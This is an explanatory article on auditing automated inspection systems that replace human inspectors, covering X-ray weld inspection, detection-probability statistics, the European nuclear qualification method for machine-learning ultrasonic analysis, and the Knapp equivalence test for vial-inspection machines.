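# Auditing automated verification systems that replace human inspection

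## What an automated verification system is and what an audit of it must show

An automated verification system is a chain of sensors, software and people that decides whether a physical thing meets a requirement, replacing some or all human inspection. Such systems look for flaws in welds, defects in railway track, forbidden items in airport bags and fields that do not qualify for a farm subsidy, and one proposal would use satellites to check on missiles in their silos. Inspectors once did all this work by looking, measuring and signing a form, and they still do part of it. Owners turn to machines because human checks are slow and vary from one person to the next. But an outsider cannot tell from a system's log whether it is reliable, because the log does not show which defects the system passed as sound, and years may pass before anyone discovers them.

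*Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary for testing and certification published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines inspection as examining an object and determining whether it conforms to requirements. It defines verification as confirming, on objective evidence, that a claim about something past or present is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An audit gathers relevant information about an object and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set in advance. By these definitions, the machine verifies when it confirms that a weld meets its specification today, but its auditor mostly validates, because the auditor has to judge whether the machine will give correct results for future welds.

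Assurance is the broadest of these terms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for all the ways of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system deserves trust, and treats auditing as one specialism within it. ISO/IEC classifies assessments by who carries them out. The provider carries out a first-party assessment, either itself or through a consultant it controls. A buyer or user carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is being assessed.

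### One weld, from scene to action

Suppose a plant checks a steel weld for cracks by X-ray, and software reads the images. The check has six stages: the scene, the sensor, signal processing, the classifier, human review and action. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, simulated X-ray images of welds with 105 artificial cracks and had five people inspect the images twice. The physics of the early stages is the same whether a person or software reads the image.

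The scene is the weld and its crack. A very tight crack shows up only when the X-ray beam meets it at the right angle. A change of a few degrees can take the crack from easy to see to having no contrast, and no later stage of the pipeline can recover it.

The next component is the sensor, here a digital detector. Welds vary in thickness, and an exposure that suits the thin parts leaves the thick parts too dark to use, while one that suits the thick parts saturates the thin ones. Xia and colleagues call for two exposures because a system that takes only one will record nothing useful over part of the weld.

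Signal processing turns the detector's readings into the image that the classifier receives. The detector in this example distinguishes about 65,000 levels of grey, and a crack near the limit of detection differs from its surroundings by roughly 70 of them. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 levels. If the software maps the whole range evenly onto those 256, each new level covers 256 old ones, and the crack usually disappears because it gets the same level as its surroundings. Mapping a narrower range can keep the crack visible, but the range that reveals a crack in thick metal may hide one in thin metal.

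The classifier is the software, often a trained neural network, that labels the image as cracked or sound. It can fail when the plant changes its alloy, detector or welding method and the new images no longer resemble the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that such shifts, whether sudden or gradual, significantly degrade a model's accuracy.

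Many designs then pass some images to a person. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, describe a factory system, still in development, whose classifier defers unclear items to human review. The reviewer can fail through automation bias, the tendency to rely on an imperfect aid. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report from earlier research that people, including experts, miss problems the aid did not flag and follow its wrong advice, and that training has not prevented this.

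Finally, the plant repairs the weld, scraps it or puts it into service. If a correct alarm were attached to the wrong serial number, the repair crew would go to a sound weld and the plant would put the cracked one into service.

Scene, sensor and signal-processing failures all produce an image in which no crack is visible, so a classifier that labels it "sound" has classified the image correctly. If the people who labelled the test images also worked from the images alone, they would have labelled it "sound" too, and the test would count a missed crack as a success. This is a substantial concern, because when Xia and colleagues analysed their inspectors' results, differences between cracks accounted for most of the variation, though differences between inspectors were also appreciable.

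### Alarms and misses

To score a system, an auditor needs a reference answer, which is the best available knowledge of the inspected item's true state. Engineers often call this ground truth, though the term overstates its certainty. For a weld, it might come from cutting the metal open or from a second inspection method that relies on a different physical effect.

A few rates describe a system's performance against reference answers. Detection probability is the chance that the system flags a defect that is present, and the miss rate is one minus that probability. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of inspected items that have the defect. Detection probability usually rises with flaw size, so inspection engineers plot it as a curve against size and quote points on the curve, such as the size at which it reaches 90%.

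Take a system with a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Out of a million items, it would produce these results on average:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,093 | 979,907 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 alarm in 210 is real. The false alarms tire the people who have to follow them up, but an auditor can learn little from this rate about how well the system finds defects. The system missed 5 defects among the 979,907 items it cleared, or about 1 in 196,000. A random sample of 196,000 cleared items would contain one miss on average, but about 37% of the time it would contain none.

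For other values, if *p* is the prevalence, *d* the detection probability and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), and the share of cleared items that are misses is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). When *p* is tiny, only a small share of alarms are real and a minute share of cleared items are misses, almost regardless of how good the system is.

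False alarms are therefore easy to measure. Dividing alarms by items in the table gives 2.01%, nearly the exact false alarm rate, before anyone follows up an alarm. Misses are much harder to measure because normal operation reveals almost nothing about them. If the system's detection probability fell from 95% to 50%, the expected number of alarms per million items would drop from 20,093 to 20,048, which is well within chance variation. Confirmed defects would fall from 95 to 50, which somebody might notice, but the plant might also find fewer cracks because it is making better welds. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an independent estimate of prevalence.

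Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test get the definitive examination and most of the others do not. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening programme of 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 more cases. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying the biopsy rates to everyone in each group gives about 67 cases among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, which lowers the detection probability to 57%.

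The correction works on average, but one or two patients can change the estimate substantially. In the same example, the corrected figure would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two missed cases, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Auditors of most inspection systems have even fewer known misses to count.

When defects are rare, a tester can supply them in a known-defect trial, which runs the system on items whose defects the tester already knows. The tester can make half the items defective if necessary. The trial is blind if the system's operator does not know the defects. The difficulty is producing defects that resemble those that occur in service, and enough of them for a meaningful result. Xia and colleagues call the cost of making more than a hundred physical cracks at random places in a weld enormous, and add that a change of alloy often requires a new study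 with new samples.

### What AI evaluation brings

People who evaluate AI models have their own methods, many of them designed for systems whose input is already a file. The most common is the held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training so that the score reflects performance on new cases. Testing by subgroup or condition reports that score separately for each weld thickness or detector model, for instance, because a good average can hide a condition in which the system hardly works. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail.

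Audits also differ in how much of the model the auditor may see, from sending inputs and reading outputs to examining its internals and training records. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers, the level of confidence an audit can provide depends on how deep this access is. An explanation of an output is an attempt to show why the model gave it, often with a map of the pixels that most influenced the decision. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

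Monitoring continues the measurement after deployment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as monitoring. They want it because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot account for what happens in real ones. They focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds. The problem shown in the arithmetic above also applies to monitoring an inspection system, since a dashboard can track alarms by the hour but will not show the misses.

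### Three claims an audit may have to support

An owner, a regulator or a worried neighbour may want an audit to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the classifier is accurate. A held-out test set can support this claim if the results show misses and false alarms separately. Overall accuracy is close to useless when defects are rare. A system that cleared every item would be right about 99.99% of the time, compared with about 98% for the system in the table.

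A stronger claim is that the pipeline detects what it should. Supporting this claim requires a test that runs from the scene to the action, using real defects in physical objects or a simulation that has been checked against them. The result holds only for an operating envelope, meaning the equipment, settings, conditions and defect types that the test covered. If a plant installs a different detector, the system is outside that envelope, even if the software is unchanged.

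The public usually cares whether the world is at least as safe after inspectors are replaced. A pipeline could pass its detection test and still leave the world less safe, because inspectors notice things that are not on the checklist and take over when the machine breaks down. Their skills may also decline after the change. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths that can become cancer. After several centres introduced AI assistance, the share of examinations *without* AI in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort may explain part of the drop.

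Gan and Gan also built a model of an organisation that decides how much human practice to pay for. In their illustration, a better automated checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. The organisation then stops paying for routine practice, and its staff catch 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weaker checker. These figures come from a model with chosen parameters, not from a real workplace. They show how an audit carried out only while the checker is running could approve the more fragile arrangement.

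Comparing outcomes with and without replacement provides direct evidence about its effects. According to Lund University, the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which one or two did, depending on an AI risk score. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, so the data eventually included cancers that screening had missed. Few inspection systems have a comparable way to find what they missed. The trial also did not test removing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram.

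Showing that a system is "at least as safe" as human inspection also requires a human baseline, which often nobody has measured. For bridge inspection in the United States, Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* that there was very little data, if any, on how well a given inspector performs. They built a mock steel bridge at Purdue University with 70 known cracks in its painted parts and had 30 working inspectors examine it one at a time, at close range from a lift. The inspectors found 65% of the cracks on average, with a range from 31% to 86%. Each inspector also reported an average of 90 cracks that were not there, with a range from 14 to 268, and inspectors who raised more false alarms did not find more of the real cracks.

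Inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting a one-inch crack, and the chance reached 90% only at five and a half inches. All 30 missed one particular crack that was three and a quarter inches long. More experienced inspectors did slightly worse, if anything. The setting was artificial, because the inspectors knew they were being tested and the structure had far more cracks than they would normally meet. This may well have made them more attentive. The study still provides a measured baseline, but the inspectors' results varied widely, which makes it hard to say that a machine is as good as a human inspector. A system that found 60% of those cracks would do much better than the worst inspector in the study but worse than the average one.

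## Ultrasonic inspection of nuclear plant: blind trials on known flaws

Nuclear operators run trials on known defects, like the one on the mock bridge at Purdue University, before they rely on an inspection method in a reactor. Utilities in many European countries base these trials on the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), published by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group led by nuclear utilities. The methodology, first issued in 1995 and now in its fifth issue, predates current machine-learning systems and assumes that a person reads the signals.

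### How sound finds a crack

In ultrasonic testing, a probe on the surface of the metal sends in short pulses of sound far above the range of human hearing and records the echoes. A crack reflects part of the pulse, and the delay before the echo arrives gives the crack's distance from the probe. The equipment records a trace of echo strength against time at each probe position, and places traces from neighbouring positions side by side to form an image. Modern probes contain many small elements, and the equipment steers the beam by firing them at slightly different times. According to *Automated Flaw Detection in Multi-channel Phased Array Ultrasonic Data Using Machine Learning* (Siljama, Koskinen and colleagues, 2021), a typical modern inspection may include tens of channels, each using a different sound angle.

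Many echoes come from harmless features, such as the edge of the weld or the far wall of the pipe. Welds in austenitic stainless steel, a common material in the industry, are especially difficult to inspect because their structure carries sound differently in different directions, which fills the image with noise. To decide which echoes come from a flaw, the analyst follows each echo as the probe moves, checks whether it also appears at other angles, and works out where in the weld it comes from. If the source is a crack, the analyst estimates its size so that engineers can calculate whether the pipe is still safe.

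Reviewing the data is slow. EPRI Journal (2025), the magazine of a US research institute for the power industry, cites an estimate of about 90 minutes for a single penetration, where a tube passes through the reactor vessel wall. Certified analysts may also become scarce in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025), a study by two national laboratories for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

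Older automated systems mostly flagged any echo above a set strength. Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* that people did far better in demanding inspections, because they recognise patterns that nobody has managed to write down as rules. Machine learning takes over this pattern recognition, while the probe, the scanner and the physics stay the same.

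### The European method, step by step

Qualification starts with what ENIQ calls input information. The plant operator describes the component, the flaws that the inspection must find and the performance it must reach. Inspectors may have already found such flaws in similar components, or engineers may postulate them from experience elsewhere. ENIQ considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the type and position of the flaws. A certificate therefore doesn't show that the inspection can find flaws that nobody foresaw.

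The operator or its inspection contractor then writes the inspection procedure and a technical justification. The justification contains all the evidence that the inspection will work, including physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory measurements, earlier qualifications and field experience. It also lists the essential parameters, which are the properties of the flaw, component and equipment that significantly affect the result, and gives the allowed range for each. The qualification applies only within these ranges, which make up the operating envelope.

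If the justification is not enough, practical trials on test pieces follow, either blind or open. In an open trial, the inspectors know where the flaws are and must explain their results in detail. ENIQ prefers to qualify the procedure and equipment in open trials and the personnel separately, because a failure in a combined test does not show which was at fault. Security for blind trials resembles that of an examination, or of the secret test items used to certify airport scanners. The assessors hide the identification marks on the test pieces, lock the pieces away between trials, supervise every session and make sure no data leave the site.

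Personnel can qualify through a national certificate, an additional examination, blind trials or a combination of these. ENIQ recommends that personnel certificates expire after an agreed period. Certificates for procedures and equipment may remain valid indefinitely, as long as nobody changes the procedure, the equipment or the governing code.

A qualification body assesses the justification, plans and supervises the trials, and issues the certificates. The regulator may then use the certificates as evidence when deciding whether to approve the inspection. ENIQ calls for the body to be an independent panel of experts but accepts three forms: a third-party organisation, a permanent independent unit within the utility, or a group set up for one qualification. An outsider should find out which kind of body issued a given certificate, because a unit within the utility may be technically excellent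 but works for an employer that needs the reactor back in service.

### What Recommended Practice 13 adds

ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13, applies this method to machine-learning systems. It distinguishes four uses of a model: checking data independently after a person has analysed them, alerting a person who still looks at everything, selecting the areas that a person will look at, and doing the whole analysis alone. When a model selects the areas, nobody reviews the rest, so the qualification has to concentrate on whether the model finds flaws and locates them correctly. ENIQ concludes that every use requires qualification, including the independent check, because its results may still influence the analyst.

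The general method excludes procedures that leave decision steps to an expert's experience. A neural network also lacks written decision steps that a reader could follow. ENIQ therefore expects more experimental evidence than usual and, once the learning has stopped, treats the trained model like any other inspection software, with a version number and controlled revisions.

The developers train the model on one set of data and monitor its progress on another. The qualification body designs and controls a third set, reserved solely for qualification. All three sets need representative examples of flaws and sound metal. The developers must disclose any simulated or artificially varied data.

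Only a frozen model can qualify, so ENIQ excludes systems that go on learning in service. To allow for improvement, it describes a procedure in which the qualified version continues to do the inspections while a second copy learns from the new data. Nobody may use the second copy's results until it has qualified as a new version.

ENIQ generally prefers separate open and blind trials, but it recommends a single blind trial when software does the analysis, because the operator then matters less. The developers must not know the trial data or the details of how the system performed on them. Some flaws should be smaller than the required size, to show how much margin the system has. Others should be worst cases, which for a learned system can include flaw types that were rare in its training data as well as those that are physically hard to detect.

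ENIQ expects software to perform the same in a real inspection as in the trial, because it does not get tired or nervous. This advantage over people is real but covers only one stage of the pipeline. A frozen model gives the same output for the same input, but a worn probe or an unfamiliar weld changes the input. Under the general rules, a person's certificate expires, while one for a procedure that includes frozen software could last indefinitely.

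The recent revisions change little of this. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) clarifies how a component's importance determines how much evidence is needed. The operator sets a qualification level, based mainly on the component's safety significance and on how far its integrity depends on the inspection, and the qualification body then decides what that level requires. At the highest level, test pieces are likely to be complex replicas with realistic defects, while flat plates with simple notches may be enough at a lower one. Inspection of a simple weld in ferritic steel, which is easier to inspect than austenitic steel, can often be qualified on technical justification alone.

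The 2026 issue of the main methodology adds sections on input information and on assembling a qualification body, and a flow chart of the process. It also adds Recommended Practice 13 to its list of supporting documents, but still states a preference for open trials for procedures and equipment. A body that qualifies a learned system therefore has to depart from the main document to follow Recommended Practice 13, which dates from 2021.

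### The mathematics of detection trials

In a hit/miss trial, the system either finds each flaw or misses it, and engineers fit the curve of detection probability against flaw size to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve:

*P*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*₀ + *b*₁ ln *a*)))

Here *a* is the flaw size, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the fitted values that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The size at which detection probability reaches 90%, *a*₉₀, is exp((ln 9 − *b*₀)/*b*₁). If *b*₀ is −2.2 and *b*₁ is 3.17, with sizes in millimetres, the system detects about 10% of 1 mm flaws, 50% of 2 mm flaws and 90% of 4 mm flaws.

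Another set of flaws would give a slightly different curve, so engineers usually quote *a*₉₀/₉₅, the upper 95% confidence limit on *a*₉₀. If they repeated the trial many times, limits calculated this way would lie at or above the true *a*₉₀ about 95% of the time. In the example, *a*₉₀/₉₅ would be larger than 4 mm, and it would tend to be larger still if the trial had fewer flaws. The trial also needs some flaws that the system misses, because hits alone do not show where the curve rises.

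Fitting a curve makes efficient use of the data, since a hit at 3 mm is also evidence about detection at 4 mm. This works only if the curve has the right shape. Gandossi and Simola (2007) warn in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* that a larger crack is not always easier to find. One ultrasonic technique relies on sound scattered from a crack's tips, and a larger buried crack may have a tip closer to the surface, where the technique can miss it.

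The binomial rule gives the number of flaws a trial needs without fitting a curve. It assumes that every flaw has the same detection probability *d* and that the results are independent, so the chance of finding all *n* flaws is *dⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that *d* is at least 90%, the trial must include enough flaws that a system with *d* = 90% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Since 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, the trial needs 29 flaws, and the system must find all of them. If the trial allows up to *k* misses, the tester adds the chances of 0 through *k* misses at *d* = 90% and finds the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 5%.

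| Misses allowed | Flaws needed to show at least 90% | Chance that a system with a true detection probability of 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The last column shows how often these trials would fail a good system. A system that finds 95% of flaws exceeds the requirement, yet it fails the shortest trial more than three times out of four. Vendors will want another try, so the tester has to choose the row before the trial starts. If the tester extends the trial to 46 flaws whenever a system misses one of the first 29, a system with a detection probability of exactly 90% passes about 7% of the time, up from under 5%.

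Stricter targets quickly become impractical. Showing a detection probability of at least 95% requires finding 59 flaws without a miss, and at least 99% requires 299. Gandossi and Simola use a Bayesian calculation that initially treats every detection probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which reduces each number of flaws by one.

All of these flaws have to represent the same population. Suppose a trial includes 55 fatigue cracks and 6 cracks of another type. If the system finds every fatigue crack but only 4 of the others, it passes with 59 of 61, although it missed a third of the second type. If that type is more common in the plant than in the trial, the system will miss a larger share of flaws there than the result suggests. Separate trials for each combination of flaw type and weld avoid this problem, but four flaw types in three kinds of weld would need 12 trials, or 348 flaws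 even at 29 per trial.

The same thing can happen within one flaw type. The usual curve of detection probability against size could put average detection of 4 mm cracks at 90% when the system finds nearly all the upright cracks and few of the tilted ones. Xia and colleagues note that detection probability at a given size also varies with other flaw characteristics and with inspection conditions, and that the usual curve averages over this variation. They describe an alternative, the quantile curve, which estimates how detection varies across the population instead of giving only its mean. An engineer could use it to estimate how well the system detects the hardest tenth of 4 mm cracks.

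### 20,000 images from three cracks

Real flaws for such trials are hard to obtain, and those from nuclear plants may be radioactive. Virkkunen and colleagues made up for the shortage with virtual flaws. They scanned a welded stainless steel pipe in which a manufacturer had grown three thermal fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 mm deep. Software compared the scan point by point with an unflawed area to isolate each crack's signal, then inserted that signal elsewhere in the data. It also weakened the signals to represent smaller cracks.

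This produced 20,000 variations for training and validation. Inserting a signal can leave traces, and a network might learn to recognise the traces instead of the crack. The researchers therefore used the same software to copy pieces of unflawed data to new positions, so that signs of editing did not always mean a flaw. They then tested the network on data that human inspectors had analysed in an earlier experiment, scored both sets of results as hits and misses, and reported that the network's performance was "superhuman".

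The shared test data make this a fairer comparison than most, but the task was narrow. The experiment used a single scan line at 45 degrees, the angle at which the cracks were most visible, so the human inspectors could not compare other angles as they normally would. The training and test images also came from the same three cracks, so the experiment could not show how the network would perform on a crack it had not seen. The 20,000 images are far from equivalent to 20,000 independent trials for a claim about fatigue cracks in general. They mainly show how detection changes with the strength and position of the signals from those three cracks.

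Repeated signals can make the results of testing people misleading too. After 12 inspectors analysed data with virtual flaws, *Virtual round robin* recommended disguising the data further so that inspectors could not learn to recognise recurring patterns.

The Finnish company Trueflaw made the three cracks and the virtual-flaw software. It also sells an automated analysis system called Box, and Recommended Practice 13 lists Virkkunen as a contributor under Trueflaw's name. Such overlaps are understandable in a small field, but they make tests by outsiders more valuable.

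Elen and colleagues ran such a test of Box on ultrasonic data from their own mock-ups of welds that join two different metals. Most of the mock-ups contained thermal fatigue cracks, and a few had notches cut by electrical discharge. The version they received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 out of 40. A trial with three misses would need 76 flaws to show at least 90% detection under the binomial rule. Only 44% of the scored indications were real flaws, so there were about 47 false calls for the 37 hits.

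Scoring left some room for judgement because Box's location data were too limited to compare automatically with the known flaw positions. A senior inspector instead compared each indication with the true flaws. When a system marks many places, some marks may fall near a flaw by chance. The researchers also collected the scans by the procedure used for Box's training data, which is reasonable for a first test but keeps the system well within the conditions it is meant to handle. They gave no results for human analysts on the same scans, so the test cannot show whether replacing people with Box would improve detection.

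*Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, a later poster by Elen on the same project, reports that a newer version found every flaw in the same data but made more false calls. Its 40 hits in 40 trials would show a detection probability of at least 92.8% with 95% confidence, but only if the developers had learned nothing from the first attempt on the same flaws. The result also doesn't show whether the new version recognises cracks better or simply flags more of everything.

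### When a notch stands in for a crack

Elen and colleagues also trained their own neural network on a steel plate with four saw cuts, each reaching about 30% of the way through the plate. When they tested it on a pipe section with both fatigue cracks and saw cuts, it recognised 262 of 270 images with flaws and raised no false alarms. On a second pipe section, which had three fatigue cracks, it recognised none of the 128 images with flaws. Two of those cracks were proportionally deeper than any saw cut in the training plate, so small size does not explain the failure.

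The network also classified all 352 sound images from the second section correctly, which gave it an overall accuracy of 73%. Because it missed every flaw image without making a single false call, a plant that relied on the false call rate would have received no warning. This is a problem for ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13, which suggests watching that rate for early signs of trouble. Its reasoning is that an inspection offers far more opportunities for false calls than for misses, so a failing system should start making false calls first. Watching the rate is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and some failures do show up there. Another of the team's models, trained on the same plate, flagged 56% of the sound images from the first pipe section.

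These are counts of images, and several images can show the same flaw, so the results do not give a general failure rate. But one clear failure is enough to refute the assumption that a model trained on notches will recognise cracks. A single successful transfer also proves little, because anyone who tested only the first pipe section would have concluded that this network worked well.

### How far justification can replace trials

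No operator can make enough realistic flaws for every combination of type, size and weld, and ENIQ does not expect them to. Technical justification is supposed to extend the results from the flaws in the test blocks to all the others. In conventional ultrasonics, this step has a solid basis in physics. Engineers can calculate how an echo weakens as a crack tilts away from the beam, then test the inspection on cracks at the least favourable tilt. If it finds those cracks, they can reasonably expect it to find the easier ones.

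Gandossi and Simola tried to quantify the value of a technical justification by having experts judge how many successful trials it is worth and adding these to the real ones. In one example, a system finds all 18 flaws, which shows a detection probability of at least 85.4% with 95% confidence. The experts then credit the justification with 10 more successes, and the lower limit rises to 90%. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody observed those 10 detections. An auditor should ask for both figures, because the difference between them rests entirely on expert judgement.

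If the justification is scored honestly, it may barely reduce the number of trials needed. In another example, the target is at least 80%, which would take 13 successful trials without any justification. The experts value the justification at 10 trials but give it a score of 0.93, because old experiments suggest that the inspection might miss some defects. The justification therefore adds 0.7 of a failure, and the operator still needs 11 successful trials instead of 13. A slightly lower score can increase the number of trials needed. Gandossi and Simola also point out that the two kinds of evidence may not be independent. If a mistake in the justification leads the tester to choose the wrong flaws, it affects both the justification and the trials.

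They have a better argument for testing with difficult flaws. If the detection probability for ordinary flaws is at least as high as for the hardest ones, then finding 10 hard flaws out of 10 gives about as much confidence in the detection of ordinary flaws as finding 20 average ones out of 20. This could halve the cost of a trial. But the assumption must hold for the whole pipeline, and a learned classifier can break it. A deep crack with a strong echo is physically easy to detect, but it may still be hard for a network trained only on saw cuts.

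For a learned system, then, physical reasoning can support claims about the scene and the sensor, such as whether a flaw produces a usable signal, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that the classifier will recognise that signal. Testing recognition requires blind trials with separately made flaws of each important type, including types that were rare in training. Virtual flaws can extend these trials to more positions and signal strengths at little cost, provided the tester reports how many physical flaws they came from and uses all images derived from the same flaw for either training or testing, not both.

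Experience from operating plants could eventually provide the strongest evidence. According to ENIQ, this experience can become the most important part of a technical justification when there are enough similar components, but it often has to be validated, possibly by cutting components open. When a plant replaces a pipe, the operator could cut open some of the welds that the system had cleared. Few would contain a missed flaw, but any flaw found this way would be real and not chosen by a test designer.

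## Vial inspection in drug manufacture: proving equivalence with human inspectors

Makers of injectable drugs also test inspection machines on known defects. Reactor operators set the pass mark by stating which flaws an inspection must find, but drug manufacturers base it on the performance of human inspectors. They measure how often the inspectors reject each vial in a test kit, and a camera machine passes if it does at least as well on average.

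Particles in an injected drug can cause harms including inflammation and blood clots, according to *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024). The particles may be glass, rubber from the stopper or textile fibres. A crack in the glass is also dangerous because the contents may no longer be sterile. Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules drug makers work under, therefore requires them to inspect every container after filling and closing it, according to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*. Many drug makers then check a sample again.

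Jambon and colleagues consider it practically impossible to make particle-free injections. The official drug standards in Europe and the United States require only that injections be "practically" or "essentially" free of visible particles, so the requirement depends on what people can see.

### From the light booth to the camera

In manual inspection, a person holds each vial in a lit booth and looks for anything that should not be there. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide from the ECA Foundation in Germany, recommends at least 2,000 lux of light and about five seconds of viewing against a white background, then five against a black one. The inspector turns the vial gently to lift particles off the bottom without making bubbles. Because the work is tiring, the guide suggests a break of at least five minutes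 after every half hour and no more than four hours of inspection in total.

Semi-automated equipment carries and spins the vials while a person inspects them. A fully automated machine replaces the person with cameras. The one that Jambon and colleagues tested spun each vial, took 40 images in succession and compared them to find objects that moved against a fixed background. This distinguishes particles drifting in the liquid from scratches on the glass, which stay still. Air bubbles also drift, however, and Posset and colleagues warn that cameras cannot tell them from particles. Some machines therefore send doubtful vials to a "grey channel", where they rest until the bubbles clear and are then inspected again.

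Inspectors do not judge the same vial the same way every time. A small particle may catch the light during one inspection and be hidden during the next, so each vial has a probability of rejection. Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner based a test on this idea in 1980, and Knapp and Abramson (1990) extended it to the major imported machines then in use.

### The Knapp test, step by step

A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023), from a French industry association, describes how the drug company LEO Pharma used the test at its site in Vernouillet:

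1. The staff assembled a kit in which 10% of the units contained a particle and 90% were sound. The particles included glass, steel, plastic, fibres and rubber, in several sizes. Sound units made up most of the kit because people who expect many defects reject too readily.
2. Five inspectors each examined the whole kit ten times, which gave 50 results per unit. The share of rejections among the 50 was the unit's human rejection rate.
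3. The staff sorted the units into three zones. Those with a rate below 30% went into the acceptance zone, those from 30% up to 70% into the grey zone, and those at 70% or above into the reject zone.
4. They averaged the human rates of the units in the reject zone.
5. The machine inspected the kit 50 times, and the staff averaged its rejection rates over the same units.

If the reject zone contains *n* units, and *hᵢ* and *mᵢ* are the human and machine rejection rates for unit *i*, the machine passes when

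(*m*₁ + … + *mₙ*)/*n* ≥ (*h*₁ + … + *hₙ*)/*n*

Units in the other two zones do not affect the result, however the machine treats them.

LEO Pharma's product normally contained bubbles, so the staff also wanted to confirm that the machine had rejected defective units because of their particles. Otherwise, a rejection triggered by a bubble could have been counted as a detected particle. This meant checking about 4,000 image sequences, and they looked for a way to use fewer passes.

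The required number of passes comes from tables by Knapp and Abramson, which give a number *N* that depends on the human average and the expected machine average. The number of passes is *N*/*n*, rounded up, where *n* is the number of units in the reject zone. If both averages are 88%, *N* is 914, so a kit with 80 such units needs 12 passes and one with 30 needs 31. Under this formula, extra passes fully substitute for extra defective units, which is reasonable for estimating how well the machine handles this particular kit. But 31 passes over 30 particles provide no evidence about a particle outside the kit, just as Virkkunen and colleagues' 20,000 images could not show how their network would handle a fourth crack.

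The selection in step 3 makes the test slightly harder for the machine to pass. A unit that people would reject 68% of the time in the long run may score 72% by luck and enter the reject zone, while a unit with a true rate just above the cutoff may score below it and be left out. The human average therefore comes out a little too high. The selection doesn't inflate the machine's rates in the same way, so a machine that exactly matched people on every unit would fail more often than it passed.

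### How an average can hide a miss

Suppose a reject zone contains ten vials, and vial J holds a pale textile fibre. People and the machine each inspect every vial 50 times, with these invented rejection rates:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
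| Machine | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The machine comfortably passes the equivalence test, even though it accepts the vial containing the fibre nine times out of ten and human inspectors almost never do. It rejects vials A to E more consistently than the inspectors, which offsets its poor performance on the fibre.

If half of all defective vials in production resembled J and the rest resembled the other nine, the machine would reject about 54% of them and human inspectors about 91%. The manufacturer would have replaced its inspectors with a much worse machine that had passed the Knapp test. Jambon and colleagues report that fibres are in fact the most common defect in their production.

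Comparing each kind of defect separately would expose the problem. Posset and colleagues call for a comparison by defect category, but say that manufacturers need not compare individual containers. The outcome then depends on how the manufacturer defines the categories. The machine fails if fibres have their own category and passes if they are grouped with all other particles. An auditor should therefore ask for the vial-by-vial results, which the test has already produced.

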